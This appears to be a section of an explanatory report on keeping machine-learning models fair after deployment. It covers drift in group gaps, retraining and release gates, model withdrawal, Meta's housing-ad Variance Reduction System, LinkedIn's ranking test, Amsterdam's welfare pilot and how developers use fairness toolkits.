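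The accuracy losses have the same flaw. On the law school data, DPD fell by 96% to 97% for three models, while accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for the random forest. Some of that loss comes from the new objective. A team using this tool should therefore choose an objective that suits its own decision, and first apply it without the fairness constraint to see what the constraint adds.

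### Earlier comparisons of methods

Researchers have compared mitigation methods for years without finding one that always works best. Narla cites Friedler and colleagues (2019), who found that results depended on how they split the data into training and test sets. In contrast, *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reports that most methods varied little across ten random splits of an income dataset. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) describes a harder test, in which researchers deliberately removed people from the training data or corrupted their labels. Reweighting was among the methods whose results changed least. Chen and colleagues (2023), whom Narla also cites, tried 17 methods on five datasets.

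These comparisons mostly reuse the same few datasets and evaluate each method at a single point in time. A team can use them to pick two or three methods to try, but it still has to test those methods on its own data, and a method that works at release may stop working later.

### Ten years of predictions at veterans' hospitals

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on how gaps between groups change over time. They used 1,739,666 surgical cases from about a million patients at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then followed the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. The models did not use race as an input.

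Each model ran in two versions, one that never changed and one that was updated whenever a drift detector detected worsening calibration across all patients. A statistical test then selected the mildest correction that would help. These corrections were recalibrations, which adjust a model's scores without retraining it. Over the ten years, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

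Accuracy fell in all three unchanged models, most of all for readmission. The gaps between groups behaved in several different ways:

| Gap | Unchanged model | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Race, accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Race, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Sex, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
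| Sex, accuracy, mortality | Widened | Widened more slowly |
| Sex, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No measurable effect |
| Sex, calibration, readmission | No clear trend reported | Tended to be larger in later years, though not significantly |
| Sex, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the unchanged model in later years |

Calibration gaps by race were mostly stable whether or not the models were updated, but they widened in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission. Davis and colleagues describe no trend by race for mortality.

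In the last row of the table, the smaller gap is the worse result. The unchanged pneumonia model remained about as well calibrated for women as before but became less so for men, which narrowed the gap. This is unintended levelling down. The updates repaired the predictions for men, and the gap remained. A team that tracked only the gap would have preferred the unchanged model, even though its calibration for men was getting worse.

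The pneumonia model's accuracy also depends almost entirely on false alarms, because only 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia. In 2013 the model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it caught was about 18 points lower among women (margin of error 1 to 34). The readmission model also caught a smaller share of women's cases, by 14 points. The accuracy gap in women's favour could therefore grow even while the models miss a larger share of women's cases. The updates may have made missed cases more common overall, since they restored the readmission model's accuracy but left it catching a smaller share of readmissions than at the start.

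The gaps probably moved less than overall performance did because the update was a recalibration, which applies the same correction to everyone. Two patients who had the same score before still have the same score afterwards, so recalibration can't correct scores that are too high for one group and right for another. Recalibrating each group separately could, but then patients with the same original score would get different results depending on their group, which raises the same legal difficulty as separate thresholds.

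Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. In their discussion, they credit the updates with easing the growing accuracy gap between the sexes for pneumonia, but their trend test showed no effect. Women made up only 9% of the cases, and all the patients were veterans. The study is still good evidence that gaps drift in real patient data, and that a routine update can close them, widen them or leave them unchanged.

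### Retraining after a general drift alarm

Many pipelines retrain automatically when they detect drift. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) includes a typical simple rule, tested on airline data, that retrains the model when a drift score stays above 1.8 for three periods in a row. Like other pooled drift tests, this rule may miss a decline in a small group. When it does trigger retraining, it doesn't prevent the new model from being worse for that group. If 91% of cases involve men, as among the veterans, a gain of 1 percentage point in accuracy for men outweighs a loss of 5 points for women, so the pipeline would record an improvement and release the update.

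Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, built an artificial loan example in which retraining widened the gap. At first, income alone decided who got a loan. The researchers then changed the data so that older applicants had lower incomes and age itself counted against them:

| Model, tested after the change | Accuracy | Older applicants approved | Younger applicants approved | Ratio |
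|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 36% | 72% | 0.50 |
| Retrained for accuracy | 100% | 25% | 79% | 0.32 |
| Retrained for equal approval rates | 71.8% | 45% | 44% | 1.04 |

The second model makes no errors, so its EOD is 0 and it would pass an audit based on error rates. Whether it is fair depends on what the labels record, which automatic retraining can't detect. These labels record whose loans were approved, so the model has learned to copy a process that had begun to penalise age. If they had recorded who repaid, the model would be accurately predicting a real difference.

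Refusing to update is no answer either. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four strategies for a model that predicts dangerously high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They had about 11,300 weekly records from 496 patients, in four datasets. Gaps in true positive rates, averaged across the datasets, were as follows:

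| Strategy | Sex | Age | Carers' education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Retrain on the latest batch only | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Retrain on a random sample of past data | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Retrain on all past data | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining on all past data gave smaller gaps in every column than never retraining, and it also gave better predictions. Using only the latest batch produced the smallest gap of the four approaches for sex, although Bilionis and colleagues write that it consistently widened disparities. Each dataset had 99 to 181 patients, divided into six batches, so many of these differences may be noise.

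In one study, successive versions of a model disagreed about the same case for up to 7% of predictions. Patients from lower-income families were more likely to have unstable predictions than those from higher-income families (5.4% against 3.6%). An update can thus reverse decisions about individuals while the gap between groups stays the same. A team can check for this by counting reversals in each group.

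A safer design lets an alarm start retraining but not release the new model. The pipeline monitors each group as well as the total, and any alarm produces a candidate model. The candidate must then pass the release gate, where its results for each group are shown beside those of the current model. If a gap between groups raised the alarm, someone should look for the cause before retraining, since training on the same biased labels will usually reproduce the gap. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of tools for diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with simple recalibration and moving to partial or full retraining only if needed. This keeps changes small, but recalibrating the model for all groups together is unlikely to fix a problem that affects only one.

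### Comparing the repaired model with the old one

For the re-test, the team should run the old and new models on the same new people, which removes the differences between two samples.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) turns this comparison into a release rule. The team sets the largest loss in performance it would accept for each group. It releases the new model only if the data show that no group has lost more than that, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the team repairs the model again after a failure, it must test the repair on new data, unless it planned a series of tests in advance. The rule also prevents levelling down, provided that the performance measure captures what each group could lose.

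This applies the strict rule for release gates to a change. In a simulation with 32 groups of 512 cases each, a rule that blocked an update only when harm had been demonstrated released a harmful update 99.7% of the time, while the strict rule released one 2.6% of the time. The 99.7% figure is close to a worst case, because the harm exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002, which hardly any test could detect.

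The strict rule needs about 8,400 cases in each group to give an 80% chance of release, according to the formula of Zhang and colleagues, if there are two groups, the tolerance is 0.05 and the new model is exactly as good as the old one. More precise tests would need fewer. In Zhang and colleagues' trials on images of handwritten digits, no update passed the rule, even when average accuracy had improved, because the samples were too small. The rule also assumes that the old model is an acceptable fallback. That may be untrue after a failed fairness check, so the team should also require the new model to meet the original limit.

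Comparing the sizes of two gaps introduces a further error, because chance inflates the measured size of a gap that is close to 0. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model's true gap is 0 and the new one's is 5 percentage points. With 500 relevant people in one group and 2,000 in the other, audits would overstate the old gap and so report an increase of only about 3 points on average. Averaging over more periods of the same size doesn't help, because each period's estimate has the same bias.

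The switch between interval methods that Ceross and Zhu tested also produced false findings of improvement. Across 2,000 simulated audits, the number of correct verdicts rose from 78 to 376, but the number of wrong ones rose from 3 to 43, and 13 of the 43 wrong verdicts were that the gap had shrunk when it hadn't. The remaining audits were inconclusive.

In one study of US census data, regular updates to a model that predicts employment reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by an average of 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points over the same periods. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead. A report on a repair should therefore give each group's error rates under the old and new models, and state which population they describe.

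### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawal is the right response when the model predicts the wrong thing and nobody has a better target, or when no remedy passes a fresh test within a reasonable time. The team should set that time in advance, or a temporary exception can easily become permanent. There is little guidance on when to withdraw a model. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) list whether and when to pause a medical tool because its fairness has changed as an open question for researchers and policymakers. Hospitals have paused models for reasons other than fairness. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, users of one sepsis model temporarily switched it off after its alerts rose by 43%.

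Organisations that license a model from an outside supplier may have to consider withdrawing it sooner, because the licence can forbid them to recalibrate or retrain it. If so, they can only change the cutoff, wait for the supplier to fix the model, or stop using it. A buyer can negotiate in advance for the right to adjust the model, or for a deadline by which the supplier must do so.

When a bank withdraws a model, whatever replaces it may be less fair. The bank should audit its fallback before withdrawing the model, whether that fallback is loan officers, a simple scoring rule or an older model. A team can measure the approval rates and errors of each by group.

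A partial withdrawal may be enough. The bank can stop using the model in one region, or send uncertain cases to staff. Bilionis and colleagues tried the second approach by withholding predictions for patients who were unlike those in the training data. This reduced the gaps between family-income groups on one dataset, but widened the gap in true positive rates between age groups on another. Among lower-income patients, 8.4% went without a prediction in more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3% of higher-income patients. Whether this hurts the lower-income patients depends on how well clinicians do without the model.

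Repairing or withdrawing a model does not change the decisions it has already made. If the bank has logged every score and decision, it can run past applications through the repaired model, find the rejected applicants it would now approve, and invite them to apply again.

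## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the results so far come from stored records. Even the ten-year study of veterans' hospitals ran models on past cases. In a live system, people react to a fairness measure and someone has to pay for it, and tests on past cases can't show either of these.

### How few studies cover live systems

Nirujan and colleagues looked for studies that put responsible AI into practice in production. They found 2,590 records in six databases and removed 459 duplicates. They rejected 1,676 more based on their titles and abstracts, read the other 455 in full and kept 29. They added 11 studies by following references and citations from the most relevant papers, and four by searching 2026 conference programmes, for a total of 44.

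Two reviewers screened the papers, and they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for full papers. If each reviewer accepted 10% of the 455 papers, or about 46, a score of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on 87% of the papers, mostly by rejecting the same ones. They would both accept only about 16.

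The reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair might have chosen a noticeably different set of 44 papers. The main finding probably doesn't depend on which papers they chose, because Nirujan and colleagues gave priority to those with stronger evaluations and still found many prototypes and few long-term deployments.

Their search could also miss evidence from live systems if it was described in different terms. None of the 44 studies covers Meta's system for delivering housing adverts, although outside researchers have tested that system on real users.

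### The Meta settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over housing adverts, and the court approved a settlement within a week. Under the terms listed in the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

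The complaint concerned how Meta's algorithms select who sees an advert from among the people the advertiser has made eligible. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect this selection even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or zip code.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how. Whenever a user could see an advert, Meta holds an auction and scores each competing advert:

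total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the advert + quality score

If Meta's model predicts that men are more likely to click on an advert, the advert wins more auctions for ad space shown to men, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

### How the VRS measures and adjusts delivery

The VRS compares two shares for each group. The eligible share starts from everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta in the past 30 days. It is the group's share of all the adverts those people saw. The delivered share is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advert. The settlement calls the gap between them "variance", though it differs from variance in statistics:

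variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women and men each make up 50% of an advert's eligible audience, and 60% of its showings go to women, the variance is 10%, the share of showings that would have to move from women to men to match that audience. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, assigning someone to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

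The measure can miss severe gaps for small groups. Suppose Black users make up 12% of an advert's eligible audience but get only 2% of its showings. The variance is 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two limits. Yet eligible Black users see the advert only about 15% as often per person as other eligible users.

The baseline has a weakness too, because it counts adverts people have already seen. If Meta showed one group fewer adverts in the past month, that group's target is lower. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fairness goal shouldn't depend on earlier delivery. She also points out that the VRS covers only race and sex, and treats them separately, whereas the complaint also alleged discrimination based on religion, disability, family status and national origin.

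Once enough people have seen an advert, the VRS measures its variance. A machine-learning model then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to bring the two shares closer together. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. The summary must still carry some information about group membership, or changing the bids couldn't shift the mix of viewers. The VRS keeps measuring and adjusting throughout the campaign, and the advertiser sees neither the adjustments nor their cost.

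### Targets and outside verification

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it had agreed on targets with Meta, to be met in stages by the end of that year. Each target is the share of housing adverts whose variance must be at or below a limit. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the department accepted, checks the results. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for adverts shown more than 1,000 times:

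| Variance limit | Target, January to April 2023 | Result | Target, May to August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though in mid-2024 about one in seven of these adverts still had a variance above 10% for race. The compliance figures don't cover any period before the VRS, so they can't show how much it achieved. For race at the 10% limit, Meta beat the target by 5.0 percentage points in the first period and 4.5 in the later one. Such similar margins would be expected if Meta tuned the system to the target, but steady improvement could also produce them.

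Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its results matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse could have caught an arithmetic error this way, but would have struggled to detect a false total.

Guidehouse also created artificial users and adverts and ran them through Meta's process. In the first report, the privacy noise raised average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of artificial adverts within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, making delivery look less fair than it was. The noise also makes the result for a single advert unreliable. Over 30 runs on identical data, the measured variance of one artificial advert ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

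Imana and colleagues criticise Guidehouse's review because the firm, which Meta pays, runs no test adverts and receives no information on costs. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes. Guidehouse could perhaps have asked for more information, but its task was to check whether Meta met the agreed targets, which didn't include cost.

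### An outside test with paired adverts

Imana and colleagues ran the same advert twice, once with the VRS and once without. They switched the VRS on by labelling the advert as housing. Real housing adverts must carry that label, so the team used adverts for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. Each version had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex. Meta doesn't report the race of an advert's viewers, so the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from where Meta showed the advert. Six adverts, two attributes and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

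For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 adverts without the VRS, which left little to reduce.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with the VRS on. This is partly circular, since those adverts tend to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched more of the white voters than the Black voters to accounts, which left audiences that were about 43% Black, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%.

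The comparison is imperfect because the two versions of each advert went to different audiences, so that they wouldn't bid against each other, and competition from other advertisers may have differed. The test also measures the effect of the housing label, which could change things other than the VRS. Still, a shift this consistent over 18 pairs is good evidence that the mitigation works on the measure it targets.

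With the VRS on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. These are almost the same finding, because the budgets were fixed.

The researchers also checked which groups saw the hair product advert less when the VRS was on. In four of six comparisons, both groups did, which is levelling down. The six campaigns were too few and too small to show how often this happens. A later correction changed the figures for men but not the paper's conclusions.

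### What the settlement allowed

The terms did not prevent levelling down, because they set no minimum for how many people an advert reached. They also counted showings instead of people, so if Meta showed an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the delivered shares would be equal.

Meta's targets count every advert equally, however often it is shown. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race without adjusting the 19% of adverts shown most often. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 32,900 political adverts from 2024, because Meta publishes data on those. The 19% shown most often accounted for 78.9% of all showings.

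This shows only what Meta could have done, and Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence that Meta did not do it. For race, 85.5% of adverts with more than 1,000 showings were within the 10% limit, compared with 83.8% of all adverts with at least 300, so the smaller adverts did worse. But an advert with 2,000 showings and one with two million are in the same category, so Meta could still have exempted the very largest. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for each size of advert.

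### A simpler alternative

Imana and colleagues then split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group.

So fairness doesn't require the extra cost of the VRS. But that doesn't mean budget-splitting is ready for use. The researchers warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal showings, and most advertisers don't know the race of the people in their audience. They suggest that Meta could split budgets itself, using the race estimates it already makes for the VRS. Meta would then be dividing people by estimated race and deciding how much to spend on each group, which would need separate legal scrutiny.

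### Where there was no legal target

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) is Meta's account of the VRS, written by the company's head of civil rights. Austin presents the system as the result of more than a year's work with the government and cites Guidehouse's reports as confirmation that it meets the agreed standards. Meta voluntarily extended it to US adverts for jobs and credit in October 2023. Austin doesn't discuss what the system costs advertisers or how many people their adverts reach.

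Imana and colleagues tested the voluntary version by giving the hair-product advert different labels:

| Label | Share of showings that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With the employment and credit labels, variance stayed above 10%. Meta says it uses the same technology for housing, employment and credit adverts, but only housing had targets that a court could enforce. This is the best available evidence on the effect of legal pressure, although it comes from one advert and three audiences. Meta may also have had technical reasons to tune the system differently for each type of advert.

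The paired adverts isolate the effect of the mitigation fairly well, and the labels give a hint of the law's effect. The effect of measuring alone is unknown because the VRS always measures and adjusts together. What Guidehouse's review added is also unknown, because every housing advert was subject to it.

### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, a date the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also gives. It is unclear from the public record whether oversight ended then or whether the VRS still runs. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest report listed there is from December 2024. Austin's page had no further reports by July 2026, despite a promise there in December 2023 to post them as they came out.

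The special rules for these adverts still exist in some form. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a minor edit in September to Meta's page on employment, housing and financial adverts. The edit doesn't show whether Meta still adjusts how it delivers these adverts.

Outsiders could check whether variance for housing adverts has risen since June 2026 by repeating the paired test. The original 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in advertising. A rise towards the level of the job and credit adverts would be much stronger evidence that legal pressure had kept the variance down.

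### LinkedIn's randomised test

When a recruiter searches LinkedIn for candidates, a model ranks the people who match. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that LinkedIn added without a court order, which reorders the results to adjust the gender balance near the top. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the step aims to keep women at about 40% of the top 10, the top 25 and so on.

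LinkedIn compared the two rankings in a randomised test on live searches. The new ranking nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, with no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates accepted. LinkedIn then introduced it for all users of its recruiting product.

The first result is almost guaranteed, since the added step directly controls the quantity being measured. The second is more informative, because recruiters could have reacted badly and apparently didn't. But a representative page of results doesn't mean more women get interviews or jobs. If few women match a search, perhaps because of how the recruiter worded it, the step preserves that imbalance.

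Randomisation separates the effect of reordering from all other factors, including the effect of measurement, since both rankings were measured. The test did not examine legal pressure or outside review, and LinkedIn ran it and reported the results itself. The test is also seven years old. In 2023 LinkedIn staff described a broader approach that separates equal treatment by the model from the company's equity goals for its products, so the 2019 ranking may not reflect current practice.

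### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam's experience shows why a repaired model needs testing in live use. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for further investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city trained the model on past investigations and found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. Its developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank.

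In a live pilot in 2023, the model showed new gaps, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also failed to improve on the existing process, and the city abandoned it.

One possible reason is that the training data covered people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants, so weights that balanced the first group might not balance the second. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, or chance may have played a part because the pilot was short. The city could have distinguished the first two explanations by running the original model on the same new applications without acting on its results.

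Measuring had a clearer effect here than mitigation. If the city had stopped after its test on stored data, it would have had a reassuring result but a model with new disparities. The city withdrew Smart Check without a court order, well before the journalists published their investigation.

### An experiment on the practice itself

The Meta and LinkedIn experiments test particular mitigations. They don't show whether a team that uses release gates and monitoring ends up with smaller gaps than a team that doesn't. Comparing a company before and after it adopts these practices wouldn't show this either, because gaps can change on their own, as the veterans' data showed.

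A better test would need an organisation with many models, such as a hiring vendor that builds one for each position. It could assign the models at random to three conditions, with the same mitigation tools available in each:

| Condition | Developers see the gaps | A gate can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |

A separate team would measure live decisions in all three conditions. The difference between conditions 1 and 2 would be the effect of showing developers the measurements, and the difference between 2 and 3 would be the effect of the gate. To test outside review, the organisation could randomly select half the models in each condition and tell their developers that an independent auditor will examine their results.

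The experiment would have to be large, because what counts is the number of models, not the number of applicants. Suppose the gap in selection rates varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the practice reduces the average gap by 0.02. An 80% chance of detecting that takes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 141 models in each condition

or about 420 in all. Pymetrics, with models for 1,746 positions, would have had enough. But developers who see the gaps in one model may apply what they learn to their others, so it would be safer to assign whole teams, which requires more models still.

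Error rates would be hard to compare between the conditions because decisions can change outcomes. Nirujan and colleagues give the example of a hospital model whose warning leads doctors to prevent the event it predicted, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Hiding known gaps from developers is also hard to justify if applicants are being harmed, so the separate team would need the power to step in when a gap passes an agreed limit. Alternatively, the organisation could introduce the gate to every team in random order over a year or so. Teams still waiting would serve as the comparison, and none would go without the gate permanently.

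## Who uses the checks, who acts on them and what the law requires

An experiment like that needs teams that already run fairness checks or are willing to start. Surveys and public code suggest that many developers know of such checks, but there is little evidence that they use them routinely. A team that measures a gap also needs someone with the time and authority to act on it.

### What developers report

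Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2024), in *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*, selected 135 research articles from an initial 650 and grouped the methods they found into 28 practices:

| Phase | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 3 | Interview legal experts about which constraints apply |
| Data preparation | 7 | Add records from an under-represented group |
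| Model building | 4 | Penalise unfairness during training |
| Training and testing | 6 | Edit feature values to look for causes of unfairness |
| Verification and validation | 5 | Set a minimum level of fairness for each group |
| Maintenance | 3 | Analyse the outcomes of the model in use |

The list reflects what researchers publish. The most cited practice, a family of specialised training methods, appears in 27 of the articles. Only three practices concern a model after release, and none covers who receives an alarm or who may override a failed test.

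In *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective*, the same team (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers about the 28 practices. They collected 246 responses through the recruitment site Prolific and kept 155. Most of the people they excluded had no experience of machine-learning engineering. Each respondent saw nine or ten practices, so 47 to 56 people rated each one. They scored its impact on fairness, how often developers apply it and how much effort it takes, from "very low" to "very high".

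The researchers grouped practices with similar ratings. No practice had mostly low ratings for impact. The four practices used most often all belong to data preparation. Frequency ratings for 12 others ranged from low to high, and those for the remaining 12 centred on average. Three practices stood out as the most laborious: interviews and similar methods for setting requirements, balancing several objectives at once, and multitask learning, which here means training a model to do well for each minority group.

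Voria and colleagues suggest that developers favour easy practices over effective ones. This fits balancing and transforming data, which are among the most used practices but in the lowest of the three groups for impact. It doesn't fit multitask learning, which respondents rated among both the most used and the most laborious practices.

The frequency ratings are weak evidence of actual use because they mix behaviour with intention. The researchers describe them as covering how often practitioners adopt a practice "or are willing to adopt" it. At most 5% of answers were "I have no idea", although the list includes specialised methods and 59% of respondents had only one to three years of experience in their current role. Voria and colleagues take the low figure as a sign of expertise, but it could also mean that people rated practices from the descriptions, which came with an example based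 on COMPAS.

Respondents also thought fairness work late in the pipeline took less effort than earlier industry research had found. People who have never run a fairness monitor may underestimate the work of matching decisions with group labels and with outcomes that arrive later.

### What public code contains

Code is more direct evidence of use. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 open-source fairness libraries, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. They found 1,885 candidates in March 2025 and kept 204 after removing projects that never called the library or that used an unrelated one with the same name.

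About 71% of these 204 projects were tutorials, exercises or explorations. The other 60 dealt with a real-world use such as credit approval or predicting which patients would stay in care. Only eight of the 204 supported the development or operation of machine-learning systems, where one would expect an automated release gate.

Two-thirds of projects used a library after labelling the data, 63% after building features and 43% after evaluating the model, with some using one at more than one stage. Of the 60 real-world projects, 50 relied on basic measures such as counts of false positives, from which a developer can build a fairness metric, and ten applied a ready-made group metric. None used the libraries' metrics for subgroups, so they could easily have missed gaps that appear only for combinations of attributes.

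Using a fairness library doesn't prove that a project checks fairness. One project in the study used such a library only for a data-preparation function unrelated to fairness. The 71% figure may overstate the share of learning projects, because Das and colleagues excluded real-world projects with only one contributor. They also had no access to companies' private code. The number of projects using these libraries has grown, but so has machine learning on GitHub, and the researchers say the libraries' share may not have risen.

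Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' GitHub pages. Besides reporting bugs and installation problems, users asked which method to choose and struggled to work out what fairness meant in their case. Many did not know how to check the result after applying a mitigation.

Earlier interviews pointed to similar problems. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners to think aloud while using toolkits, then ran an online survey. Participants wanted help relating the metrics to their own products and explaining results to colleagues outside engineering. The newer studies suggest that these needs remain and that most visible use of the toolkits is still for learning, but they don't show how often a company's fairness check changes a release.

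### When nobody acts on a result

Few companies have a role devoted to fairness. According to Voria and colleagues, earlier research found that the work usually falls to general engineers who also have to make systems accurate and scalable. Responding to a fairness alarm takes time from the tasks their managers judge them on.

Suppose the bank's monitor sends its alarms to a shared mailbox. The engineers assume the credit-risk department will decide whether the gap matters, while the credit-risk department assumes the engineers are fixing it. If the gap in approval rates is 0.08 and 40 people from the smaller group apply each week, that group gets about three fewer approvals a week than it would at the other group's rate, or about 83 fewer over six months.

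The bank can prevent this by naming one person and a deputy for each alarm, setting a deadline for a decision, and specifying what happens if neither responds. In that case, the bank might send borderline applications to staff. Restoring the previous model automatically is riskier, since its gap may be larger. The bank can also trigger a test alarm every few months and time the response.

Another failure occurs when the gate blocks a model on the day the bank has promised to launch a product. The head of the product asks for a temporary override, and nobody returns to the problem once the model is live. An expiry date on the override helps only if it is enforced. For example, the deployment system could withdraw the model on that date unless someone outside the product team renews the override.

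If managers override nine of 12 blocks in a year, developers will learn that failing a check has no consequences. But managers may have good reasons, since a strict gate with small samples blocks many fair models. Someone has to review the blocked models before concluding that managers are ignoring the rule.

A team can also meet its metric while the harm continues. The bank might approve half of the applicants in each group, for a DPD of 0, but charge borrowers in one group 8% interest and those in the other 6%. On a $10,000 loan, the first group pays about $200 more in the first year. The gate measures only approvals, so the model passes every time. Meta's settlement had a similar weakness, since its targets covered the mix of people who saw an advert but not how many saw it. The person responsible for the check should also look at other measures, such as prices, complaints and successful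 appeals by group.

Voria and colleagues conclude that staff awareness and institutional commitment may determine whether fairness practices are adopted. Their survey covered only impact, frequency and effort, so this conclusion rests mainly on earlier studies.

### Do automated checks encourage box-ticking?

Critics argue that an automated check reduces a difficult judgement to keeping a number below a limit. Once the check passes, developers have less reason to ask whether the model should exist, whether its target makes sense or whom the chosen groups leave out. Because software can easily measure differences in predictions, these may draw attention away from harms that are harder to count, such as the extra paperwork that Ragnedda and Ruiu describe.

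Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and interviewed them about how they worked (*"Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?"*, 2023). They compared people who had experience with fairness toolkits with people who did not. They found that a toolkit can introduce developers to problems they had not considered, but can also narrow their attention to the metrics it provides. Much of the effect depended on the developer's background and the organisation's constraints.

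The reply is that people skip checks that aren't automated. A busy team can postpone a manual review indefinitely, and the small number of real-world projects that Das and colleagues found suggests that making a toolkit available is not enough. The developers' survey also offers some support, since it describes effort as a barrier and calls for more automation.

*JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes Retrograde, an extension for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code step by step. The extension traces where data come from and shows a notice when, for example, the user trains a model on a protected attribute or drops records with missing values. In an experiment, the researchers asked 51 data scientists to build a loan model. Some saw notices throughout, some only at the end and some never.

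The notices led participants to deal with missing data, avoid using protected attributes as inputs and reduce differences in performance between groups. Contrary to the box-ticking argument, participants who saw them were also more sceptical of their own models. But the sample was small, with 51 people across three conditions, and they were working on an exercise with no product deadline. People may also start clicking through the notices without thinking after six months, which such a short experiment can't measure.

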